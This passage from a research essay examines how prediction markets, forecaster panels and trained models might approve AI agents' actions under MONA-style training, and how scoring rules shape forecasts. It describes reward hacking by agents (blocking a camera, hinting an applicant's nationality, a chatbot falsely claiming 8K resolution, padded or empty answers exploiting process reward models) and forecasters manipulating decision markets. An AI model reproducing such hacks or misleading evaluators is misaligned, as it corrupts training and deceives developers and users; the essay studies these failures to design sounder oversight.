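These results provide little evidence about pass-through, because the approval always came from a policy that behaved as intended. Adding noise made the approval inaccurate, but it was still a forecast of the right thing. Pass-through happens when forecasters accurately predict the wrong thing.

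The researchers also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

This would be a demanding test for a market because the agent can already use the hack when the test starts. Forecasters who predicted the agent's measured score would rate blocking the camera above the direct route from the first round, and the agent would probably keep hacking.

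### Zero hacks can mean that the agent learned nothing

Heath compared ordinary training and ideal approval with approval from learned models in the same grid.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with the best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the hack | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Episodes with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

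The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from reference data that the MONA team released with its code, so they don't independently confirm the original result. The learned approver was new and consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, and the other estimated how likely it was to belong to a hack. Heath used the difference between the two estimates as the approval.

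In about 88% of its episodes, the agent with the learned approver neither hacked nor did the task. It seldom got even one box into the hole, so it had few chances to score twice. The hack also takes more steps than the honest route, so it would probably appear later in training. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, at most about 0.3% of the original length, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have become competent and honest, or started to hack. Heath acknowledges that the approver may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour.

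Even a long and successful run would provide little evidence about prediction markets, because Heath's classifiers learned from examples labelled as intended or hacked. Forecasters who are scored on measured reward don't have such labels and have no reason to use them.

A tester should therefore report how often the agent does the task properly as well as how often it hacks, and should keep training until the agent is competent. If a tester sees no hacks in n independent episodes, the true hack rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or about 3% for 100 episodes.

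### When showing outcomes to evaluators helps

By contrast, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators gave better feedback after seeing a simulated outcome. In its main example, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the chatbot's table of each product's features. When ratings came straight after the conversation, the chatbot learned to please the shopper with false claims, for instance that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

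In the alternative method, a language model simulated the purchase and what the shopper would then find out before the evaluator gave a rating. The evaluator during training was also a language model. The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. They scored each choice 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise a positive number up to 1, depending on the price.

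| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings often led them to buy the wrong thing.

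This result is compatible with the loan experiment because the hacks are different. The chatbot's hack is a single step, one misleading reply. That reply can't change the television's resolution, so the simulated outcome shows that the reply was misleading. But in the loan task, the outcome came from a model that had read the agent's summary, so the agent could change the outcome by changing the summary's tone.

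The two studies also differ in whether the measured outcome matched what people wanted. The shopper wanted 8K resolution, and the simulation checked for it. The loan data rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the designers did not want. Outcomes are therefore a good way to catch an agent that merely persuades its evaluator, provided that the agent can't improperly influence them and that they record what the designer cares about. If either condition fails, outcome-based approval can reward the hack.

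Farquhar and colleagues discuss Liang and colleagues' work but still prefer ratings given in advance, with other methods to catch single-step hacks. They think this approach will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. That is a judgement about which kind of hack will matter more, and neither experiment measured both kinds in the same task.

### Reward models that forecast outcomes

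Some AI developers already train agents with automated forecasters. A process reward model scores each step of an agent's work. Developers train some of these models to predict how a run will end, which makes them forecasters scored on outcomes, even though they involve no money.

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) built a process reward model for ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. The agent played 10,000 episodes. For each action, Choudhury averaged the final rewards of the episodes that included it, and trained the reward model to predict this average. The agent then learned to choose the actions with the highest predictions, one turn at a time. After each round, Choudhury retrained the reward model on the new agent's episodes.

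This is very close to MONA with an outcome-scored forecaster as the approver, and repeating the rounds is an approximate form of policy iteration. The agent's success rate in unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% before the first round to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after the first, second and third rounds. Success here meant actually doing the chore, but nothing in the procedure would distinguish a chore done properly from a trick that earned the same reward.

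Choudhury found a different failure when training continued past 400 steps in one round. Success fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted score kept rising, because the agent had found actions that the model overrated. Choudhury trained several models on different parts of the data, hoping that their disagreement would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together. Retraining on fresh episodes did help. But the updates that correct a forecaster's errors also teach it which hacks work, which makes it hard for a developer to decide whether to retrain.

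The gap between score and success can be much wider. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics using only a process reward model's scores. The scores rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. Style accounted for about 43% of the gain in score. The language model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning when the reward model estimated the chance of success, and to avoid errors by writing almost nothing when the reward model was built to find the first error.

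Step-level scores have produced other odd habits:

- In *ScalePRM* (2025), agents padded their solutions with extra steps. When the reward model judged the whole response without checking its format, they failed the set problem, added one that was already solved and got full marks.
- *Stop Summation* (2025) describes an agent that answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or with nothing at all.
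- *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns. The system cut off 44.1% of its runs, compared with 0.3% when the agent trained on outcomes alone.

Some of these scores did not come from forecasters of outcomes. The reward model in *ScalePRM*, for instance, learned without any correct answers. The cases show that an agent can exploit a learned approver's mistakes, whatever the approver learned from.

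*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) says that step-level models are easier to hack than models that judge only the final result, because the latter rely on verified answers. That reasoning is reasonable for mathematics, where an agent can't change the right answer, but it doesn't apply to the camera grid, where the agent can corrupt the final result.

The usual remedies don't suit MONA either, because they reward the agent for real outcomes, which MONA keeps out of its reward. *Stop Summation* adds rewards for verified answers, and the video-editing researchers phased out the step-level score early in training and then relied on outcomes.

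### Telling pass-through from forecasting errors

An agent receives high approval for bad work when it exploits a forecaster's mistakes or when it benefits from pass-through. A developer can tell which happened by comparing the forecast with two other numbers.

| | Forecast | Measured outcome | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | High | High | Good |
| Exploited forecasting error | High | Low | Usually bad |
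| Pass-through | High | High | Bad |

Forecasting platforms routinely check forecasts against results, but this catches only forecasting errors. Choudhury's agent and those of Tiwari and colleagues exploited such errors. In a case of pass-through, the forecasters have an excellent record, and the problem can be found only by measuring the intended outcome separately. The clearest experimental example of pass-through is the loan agent whose approval came from trial runs.

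None of these experiments used a real prediction market or a paid panel of forecasters as the approver. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a market only as a hypothetical case. The evidence about markets is therefore indirect, and it is still unknown how often human forecasters would spot a hack and account for it in their forecasts.

A developer could start to answer this question without training an agent, using the loan task. The developer writes two summaries of each application, a neutral one and one whose tone hints at the applicant's nationality. One panel forecasts the reward for the final decision and earns money for accuracy. Another panel receives a flat fee, sees no results, and rates how well each summary would help someone make a fair decision. If the first panel rates the hinting summaries higher and the second doesn't, paying for accuracy has let the hack through.

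Forecasters can learn from results, so a reassuring first round isn't enough. The developer should show the first panel which summaries scored well and repeat the exercise with new applications.

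## Choosing the question and scoring forecasts about actions

When forecasters pass a hack on to the agent because they accurately predicted the wrong thing, the developer can ask them to predict something else. The developer must also decide how to pay for forecasts about actions the agent never takes, because no result will show whether those forecasts were right.

### What should resolve the question

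In the coding example, a market on whether the program will pass the agent's own tests gives a probability of 0.98 with easy tests and 0.70 with thorough ones, so it favours the easy tests. The question is convenient because its answer arrives within minutes, takes almost no resources to obtain and leaves little room for dispute. But the answer is also the agent's measured reward, so the market approves the hack of writing easy tests.

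The developer could instead ask, "Will a later panel judge the code correct?" The panel would know more than the forecasters did, because it would have the finished program, a record of how the agent wrote it and time to run further tests. If the panel made no mistakes, accurate forecasts would be 0.70 for the thorough tests and 0.30 for the easy ones, so approval would favour the thorough tests.

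Real panels do make mistakes. Suppose the agent has written easy tests and the panel then passes every correct program, but also a share x of the incorrect ones. The chance of a favourable verdict is

0.30 + 0.70x

If the panel never misjudges the programs that follow thorough tests, the forecast for thorough tests stays at 0.70. The easy tests get a higher forecast only if 0.70x is greater than 0.40, so x, the share of bad programs the panel misses, must exceed about 0.57. If the panel missed a fifth of the bad programs, the forecast for the easy tests would be 0.44, still well below 0.70.

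If the panel also rejected a tenth of all correct programs, the forecasts would be 0.63 for the thorough tests and 0.27 + 0.70x for the easy ones, and that threshold would fall to about 0.51. Training can also raise x, because the agent earns approval for any program that forecasters expect the panel to pass, including faulty ones. A developer who measures x only once, on an untrained agent's mistakes, will probably underestimate it. It's safer to keep slipping programs with known faults into the panel's work, including the kinds of faults the agent has recently learned to produce.

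The ranking of the two kinds of test depends mostly on whether the panel makes more mistakes about one kind of work than the other. If it passed the same share x of bad programs after both, the forecast for the thorough tests would be 0.70 + 0.30x. That is 0.40(1 − x) above the forecast for the easy tests, so the thorough tests would stay ahead unless the panel passed everything. The easy tests can get the higher forecast only if they lead to faults that the panel finds harder to see. Forecasts reflect the errors of whatever resolves the question, even when the forecasters can see those errors.

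The developer could also ask whether the program will still be in use a year from now. This seems closer to what the designer wants, but many things besides code quality affect the answer. Suppose that half of the correct programs and 30% of the incorrect ones survive the year. The forecasts are 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44 for the thorough tests and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36 for the easy ones.

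| What resolves the question | Thorough tests | Easy tests | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | 0.70 | 0.98 | Minutes |
| A panel that misses 20% of bad code after easy tests | 0.70 | 0.44 | Days or weeks |
| Whether the program is in use after a year | 0.44 | 0.36 | A year |

The year-long question ranks the tests correctly, but with a gap of only 0.08, so forecasting errors of just over 0.04 in opposite directions could reverse the order. It also covers everything the agent does during the year. If the agent could keep a bad program in use by discouraging complaints, forecasters would count that in the program's favour. With a longer question, the approval reward can therefore encourage longer hacks.

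For most work, a later panel is the best of the three if the developer can measure how often the agent's bad work fools it. The long-run result is more useful for checking a sample of the panel's verdicts.

### Correcting for a slow or fallible resolver

Researchers who collect forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate have had to deal with results that arrive late and may be wrong. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that collected forecasts on claims from about 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. Other teams planned to repeat only about 100 of the studies with new data and check about 150 more against existing data, and those results would take a year. The researchers worried that forecasters would lose interest, and they regarded a single replication as only a proxy for the truth.

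Their answer was a surrogate scoring rule, which scores a forecast against a fallible verdict and corrects for the verdict's known error rates. Take the panel that passes every correct program and a share x of the bad ones. Let S₁ be the score that a forecast would earn if the program were correct, and S₀ the score if it were not. The rule works as follows:

- If the panel passes the program, the forecaster receives S₁.
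- If the panel rejects it, the forecaster receives (S₀ − xS₁) / (1 − x).

With x = 0.20 and a forecast of 0.30, the Brier scores are S₁ = 0.49 and S₀ = 0.09, where lower is better. A rejection is then scored as (0.09 − 0.098) / 0.80 = −0.01. For a bad program, the forecaster's average score is 0.20 × 0.49 + 0.80 × (−0.01) = 0.09, the same as with a panel that made no mistakes. The best forecast for the easy tests is therefore 0.30 again, not 0.44.

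The correction protects the developer only if it uses a separate error rate for each kind of work. Suppose the panel passes 60% of the bad programs after easy tests and none after thorough ones, but the developer assumes 20% for both. The best forecasts become 0.65 for the easy tests and about 0.63 for the thorough ones, so the hack still ranks higher. Applying the same correction to every forecast can't change their order, because a higher original forecast always gives a higher corrected one.

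Liu and colleagues estimated the error rates from the participants' own predictions across many questions. This let them award monthly prizes long before any replication had finished, and participation rose. But such an estimate is unlikely to reveal a blind spot that all the participants share. A coding agent's developer can do better by planting programs with known faults.

### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

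Even a perfect panel can judge only work that has been done. If the agent proposes two ways to repair a program and carries out one, nobody will learn how the other would have turned out. But the developer needs forecasts for both to compare them.

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a solution he called a decision market. The decision maker opens a separate prediction market for each possible action to forecast the outcome if that action is taken. When trading ends, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. The market for that action pays out as usual, and the others are voided and their traders refunded.

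Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that always choosing the highest-priced action gives traders an incentive to make false forecasts. A trader can earn money only on the action that is taken, and the trader's own forecasts help decide which action that is.

Suppose the market puts the chance of success at 0.75 for repair A and 0.30 for repair B. A trader knows that the true chances are 0.80 and 0.60. The market uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. It pays each trader the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. If the trader corrects both forecasts, the developer chooses A, the bets on B are void and the trader expects to earn

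0.80 ln(0.80/0.75) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.25) ≈ 0.007

The market was already nearly right about A, so there is little to earn there. The trader's valuable knowledge is about B. If the trader corrects B to 0.60 but also pushes A down to 0.50, the developer chooses B. The false forecast about A costs nothing because that market is now void, and the trader expects to earn

0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.70) ≈ 0.192

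That is about 27 times the payoff from honesty, and the developer's chance of success is 60% instead of 80%. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that what someone does in a void market has no financial effect on them.

The trick works best for the last person to trade. If another trader also knew the truth about A and could still trade, that trader would expect to earn about 0.193 by moving A from 0.50 back to 0.80. The developer would then choose A, and the first trader would expect to lose about 0.186. An open market with many informed traders is therefore better protected than a single forecaster, who always forecasts last. The forecaster doesn't have to intend any deception. If training rewarded whatever scored highest under this rule, a forecasting model could learn to give falsely low forecasts for actions that the developer already understands well.

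### Giving every action a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a way to reward honest forecasts. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken, however good or bad its forecast. They then draw an action at random according to those chances, observe the result and divide each forecaster's score by the chosen action's chance. An action with a 5% chance is scored only one time in 20 on average, but its score is multiplied by 20, so the action's chance doesn't affect the forecaster's average score.

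*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, students will neglect the rest. The assistant must give every question some chance of being marked, and give more weight to the marks for questions that are less likely to be chosen.

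In the example with the two repairs, suppose the developer has a 95% chance of choosing the higher-priced repair and a 5% chance of choosing the other.

| How the developer chooses and scores | Trader's expected score for honesty | Trader's expected score for pushing A to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher-priced action | 0.007 | 0.192 |
| Takes the other action 5% of the time, ordinary scores | 0.016 | 0.173 |
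| Takes the other action 5% of the time, scores divided by the chance | 0.199 | 0.006 |

Randomising alone hardly helps, because the trader can still steer the developer towards B most of the time. Once the developer also divides the scores, the trader expects to earn 0.007 from correcting A and 0.192 from correcting B, whichever is the favourite. A trader who pushes A down now loses 0.186 on average.

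Chen and colleagues also proved that every decision market needs the randomness. If an action has no chance of being taken, its outcome can't affect what forecasters earn, so they have no reason to state what they believe about it. The guarantee covers only one forecast at a time, so someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading the others first and correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

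The draw also protects against a problem that would arise even if every trader were honest. The price of an action is a forecast of what will happen if the developer takes it, and the developer's reasons for taking it may be evidence that it will succeed. Suppose a database migration succeeds 90% of the time when a private review finds no problems and 30% of the time when it finds some, and the two findings are equally likely. If the developer migrates only after a clean review, traders will correctly price success at 0.90, even though a migration chosen at random would succeed only 60% of the time. An agent trained on that price would learn to overvalue migrations. If the developer pays traders only for cases in which the draw picked the action, the choice doesn't depend on the review, so traders would price success at 0.60.

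### What a 5% chance costs an AI agent

In the example, the worse repair lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so taking it 5% of the time lowers the chance by one percentage point on average. This is a small loss if all the candidate actions are harmless, but the average does not reflect two problems.

The payments become very uneven. Suppose the developer pays $100 for each unit of logarithmic score. A trader who honestly corrects the forecast for B from 0.30 to 0.60 expects to earn about $19. But if the lottery has a 5% chance of picking B, the bet usually doesn't count, and when it does, the trader either gains about $1,390 or loses about $1,120. The developer also needs a larger reserve. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest chance a decision maker can afford to give an action by dividing the largest possible unscaled payment for that action by the budget. With a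 largest payment of $100 and a budget of $2,000, every action needs at least a 5% chance. As the chance approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) makes this easier for traders to manage by limiting their losses to the price of their shares. A share pays out only if the developer takes the action and it succeeds, and the payout is $1 divided by the probability that the developer takes the action. If that probability is 5% for B, a share in B's success pays $20. A trader who believes that B would succeed 60% of the time values the share at 0.05 × 0.60 × $20 = $0.60, and can buy it for $0.30 if the market estimate is still 30%. But even if the trader is right, the share will be worthless 97% of the time, so the trader needs patience and many such bets.

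The other difficulty is that agents take many actions. The software-engineering agents in Zhang's survey averaged about 64 turns. If a developer gave a worse action a 5% chance at every turn, about 96% of runs would include at least one, and a typical run would include three. The developer would do better to pick one turn in each run at random and hold the decision market only at that turn.

How much randomness a developer can tolerate depends mainly on whether mistakes can be undone. For a coding agent in an isolated test environment, a wrong action wastes some computing time. The developer may even be able to copy the environment, carry out both repairs and score both forecasts, which removes the need for randomness. But once an agent can send messages, spend money or delete records, a 5% chance of a bad action may be unacceptable, and the developer must exclude dangerous actions before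 the draw. Forecasters then have no reason to be accurate about the excluded actions, so someone else has to decide which actions to exclude.

A developer can avoid much of this during training by using a separate lottery to choose which proposed actions to carry out and score. The market prices serve as approval rewards, and forecasters can't steer the lottery because their forecasts don't affect it. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary proper scoring rules are enough when the chances are fixed in this way. Liu and colleagues suggest the same kind of rule for replications, with a flat 5% chance for every study. At that rate, the developer can multiply the scores by 20 to keep the average payment worthwhile. An expensive panel has to review only one action in 20, and no worse action reaches the outside world. The developer should carry out the chosen actions with a saved copy of the agent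 so that later training doesn't change the answer.

Forecasters can also trust a random draw more easily when software runs it. Chen and colleagues doubted that a project manager would really hire the slower of two candidates because a random draw said to. If forecasters expect the decision maker to ignore the draw, they lose their incentive to be honest. A developer can write the draw into the training program and let forecasters inspect the code and the record of past draws.

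### Paying experts with a share of the result

Some decisions can't be made by lottery. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision maker who asks an expert for a recommendation and a forecast, and always follows the recommendation. They ask which payments would make the expert honest about both.

Ordinary accuracy scores fail because they reward experts for recommending predictable actions. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always has the same poor outcome. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the Brier score, where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one. An expert who wants the higher score will therefore recommend the bad action.

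Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any payment rule that avoids this problem amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose each share pays $1 if the recommended repair succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second costs 2 cents, and so on. An expert who recommends A, with its 80% chance of success, will buy shares until the price reaches 80 cents. The 80 shares cost $32.40 and pay $64 on average, for an expected profit of $31.60. An expert who recommends B does best by buying 60 shares, for an expected profit of $17.70. The expert therefore prefers to recommend A, and the number of shares bought shows how likely the expert thinks success is.

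This method needs no randomness, but it gives the developer less information. It can reward honesty about the best action and its expected value, but not about the spread of possible outcomes or the value of the rejected actions. MONA needs a rating for whichever action the agent tried, so a recommendation alone isn't enough. The developer could instead reward the agent for choosing what the expert recommends, but the agent would then learn only the expert's ideas.

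When there are several experts, none of them may profit from failure, so they can't be allowed to sell shares short. The developer also can't pay experts according to how much they change the forecast, as a prediction market does. Some experts will earn money for information that doesn't affect the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's payment in advance, based on how valuable their kind of information is likely to be.

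Shares can also give the expert a reason to encourage hacks. A forecaster earns as much for correctly predicting a low score as a high one, but a shareholder earns more when the score is high. If the shares pay out when the agent's own tests pass, the expert has a reason to recommend easy tests and look for more effective hacks. The choice of resolving question therefore matters more with shares, which are suitable only if a high measured outcome would also be good for the designer.

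In some cases, two experts can divide the work. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which one expert sometimes knows the best action and earns a share of the result, while another forecasts that action's outcome and earns an ordinary accuracy score. This works because the forecaster can't overturn the recommendation and so can't steer the decision towards a predictable action.

### Forecasting a proxy instead of the outcome

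A developer can also avoid the lottery by scoring forecasts against something that doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a decision maker who holds a private clue about how good an action is. Forecasters predict what the clue says, and the decision maker scores them as soon as they have finished. The decision maker then combines the forecasts with the clue and always takes the action that looks best. Forecasters gain nothing by steering the choice because their payment doesn't depend on it.

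In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the clue is a 1 with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. A forecaster who gives an action a chance g of success should therefore predict a 1 with probability 1/3 + g/3. For the two repairs, the predictions are 0.60 for A and about 0.53 for B. The ranking is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to less than 0.07, so forecasters must be more accurate when the proxy is weak. In the simulations, simple learning programs trained under this scheme performed nearly as well as an ideal reasoner with access to all the clues.

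If the decision maker doesn't have their own clue, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest two other sources. An adviser can supply one in return for a share of the result. Alternatively, two people can each report a clue and earn money when their reports agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Neither the adviser nor the pair may collude with the forecasters.

For an AI agent, the clue could be an expert's confidential review of an action before the agent carries it out. The forecasters would predict the reviewer's verdict, and the developer could pay them the same day. But the method assumes that each person's clue is independent of the others' once the action's true quality is known. That assumption would fail if the reviewer and the forecasters all read the same persuasive explanation from the agent. Forecasters who noticed that the explanation was misleading would still earn the most by predicting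 that the reviewer would believe it.

Some newer designs, called self-resolving markets, don't need an outside answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) considers them for questions that nobody can verify. It concludes that traders will be truthful only if they share a common prior, meaning that they would all hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. This is a demanding assumption for people judging an unfamiliar agent. The paper also describes using markets to make real-world decisions as a problem that is generally still hard. A developer who can run a lottery in a test environment avoids the hardest part of that problem, but still has to find a panel that seldom mistakes the agent's bad work for good.

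## Choosing the forecasters: panels, markets and trained models

Once the developer has settled on a question, they can get answers for thousands of actions by averaging a panel's forecasts, opening a market, or training a language model on questions with known answers. These approvers differ in cost, in how easily an overseer can check their reasoning, and in how many forecasters must notice a hack before the agent earns approval for it.

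### Incentives, reasons and costs

Panel members, market traders and trained models can all be scored on outcomes. A developer can pay panel members by a proper scoring rule. Traders profit only when they know something that the price doesn't yet reflect. For a trained model, the training reward serves the same purpose as these payments. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward, so better forecasts received higher rewards.

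Panel members can explain their forecasts, and an overseer can question them. A market gives only a price, and a trader who has discovered new information has good reason to keep it private until they have finished buying.

AI forecasters usually write out their reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger asked a system built by the start-up FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a 7% probability and a list of reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers search the reasoning of three AI forecasters.

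An overseer can check the facts in a forecaster's explanation, but can't easily tell whether the forecast was based on them. Turtel and colleagues also penalized their model for giving no explanation and could reward it for a good one, which teaches a model to write explanations that the grader rates highly. The explanation "easy tests nearly always pass" would be true and clear, but it would leave out that the easy tests are a hack. Farquhar and colleagues' principal-agent warning therefore also applies to forecasters who explain their forecasts.

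AI forecasts cost far less than those of the best human forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, may charge over $10,000 for one forecast and need a week to produce it. FutureSearch's system takes about ten minutes and costs the customer a few dollars. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a synthesis of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the best entrants in one bot tournament spent about $1.40 per question.

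Suppose the developer pays $100 per unit of logarithmic score in a market. On a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the developer can lose at most $100 × ln 2, or about $69.

| | Panel | Market | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for | Accuracy | Trading profit | Accuracy |
| Reasons | Written, and open to questions | None beyond the price | Written, but perhaps not the real basis |
| Time per forecast | About a week for superforecasters | Until enough traders arrive | Minutes |
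| Cost of 5,000 forecasts | Over $50 million at superforecasters' rates | Up to about $350,000 in subsidies | About $7,000 |

Programmers who spent ten minutes on each action would be much cheaper than superforecasters, but a single programmer would need over 800 hours to rate 5,000 actions. The market figure may be too low, because $69 gives traders little reason to study a piece of code. A developer with thousands of actions will probably need a model to rate most of them and can have people check a sample.

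### How many forecasters must see the trick

Suppose the question is whether the program will pass the agent's own tests. Everyone gives thorough tests 0.70. Forecasters who miss the trick give easy tests 0.65 because such tests look careless, and those who see it say 0.98. If a share w of the panel's weight belongs to forecasters who see the trick, the average for easy tests is

0.65 + 0.33w

This exceeds 0.70 once w is above 0.05/0.33, or about 15%. In a panel of 25 with equal weights, four people are enough to give the hack the higher rating, even though the other 21 would have marked it down.

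Fewer are enough if the developer gives more weight to members with better records. On easy tests, a forecaster who says 0.98 has an expected Brier score of 0.02, and one who says 0.65 has 0.13. If the developer weights members by the inverse of their scores on such questions, a single person who sees the trick soon holds about 21% of the weight in a panel of 25. Taking the median instead of the average would keep the forecast at 0.65 until 13 members saw the trick. The median would also ignore a minority who had spotted a good but unusual plan, even though developers hire forecasters for that kind of foresight.

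In a market, traders with more money can have more influence on the forecast. With the subsidy above, one trader can move the price of easy tests from 0.65 to just over 0.70 by risking about $15. Moving it to 0.98 requires risking $286, for an expected profit of about $35. Other traders can push the price back down, but they lose money on average each time, so over many questions the better-informed traders end up with more money. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. His co-founder expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If that happens, a developer who opens a market may in practice be consulting a few trained models.

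A single trained model's forecast isn't averaged with any others, so it can jump from 0.65 to 0.98 in one update once the training data contain enough runs with easy tests. Averaging several models helps only if their forecasts don't all jump at about the same time.

Greater skill therefore increases pass-through when the question is about the agent's own tests, because a more skilled group puts more weight on a forecast of 0.98. Skill has the opposite effect with a better question, such as one resolved by a later panel that misses a fifth of bad programs. The accurate forecast for easy tests is then 0.44, and every forecaster who sees the trick lowers the average. A developer should choose the question before paying for better forecasters.

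### How accurate AI forecasters are now

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as the price of crude oil and the spread of a virus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup's questions extend only four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

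Closer comparisons favoured people until recently. Metaculus compared a team of its top human forecasters with a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The humans were ahead in all four, although one of the gaps could have been due to chance.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Half the benchmark's questions come from forecasting platforms and half from data series such as share prices. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. The test therefore found no significant difference, but this doesn't establish that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

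The superforecasters had also made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

What the forecasters could see matters more when choosing an approver. ForecastBench can give forecasters a recent market price with each question it takes from a forecasting platform. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, while none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own simple models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price would have scored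 about 71. Specialised systems may depend less on the price. But when an agent proposes an edit to a program, forecasters have no market price to copy unless the developer has opened a market.

### Models trained on resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 more that a language model generated. They tested it on 1,265 later questions. Always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

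| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, averaged over seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's price | 0.151 |

Training took about three days on eight high-end processors. A proper scoring rule relies on large penalties for rare, confident mistakes to keep forecasts honest. GRPO, the common training algorithm, shrinks those penalties because it divides the rewards on each question by their spread. With GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes produced gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for that.

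Mantic, a British start-up, reported similar gains in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post that the AI company Thinking Machines published in March 2026. Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions, again with a reward based on the Brier score. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This was marginally above the best general models. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points.

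These models worked from material that someone else had collected. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained their model to search for evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. If their score works as Turtel and colleagues' does, both models did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%. For a developer with thousands of actions to rate, the lower cost is a more useful result than the tiny difference in score.

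### Leaked answers

Waiting for events takes months, so developers often test forecasters on past questions. This only works if the forecaster can't know the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows how answers leak. For example, a test made in 2025 from resolved questions might include one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, and a yes could not have been resolved by 2025. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

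Search engines also leak later information through their rankings. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology still ranked high, probably because of its later fame.

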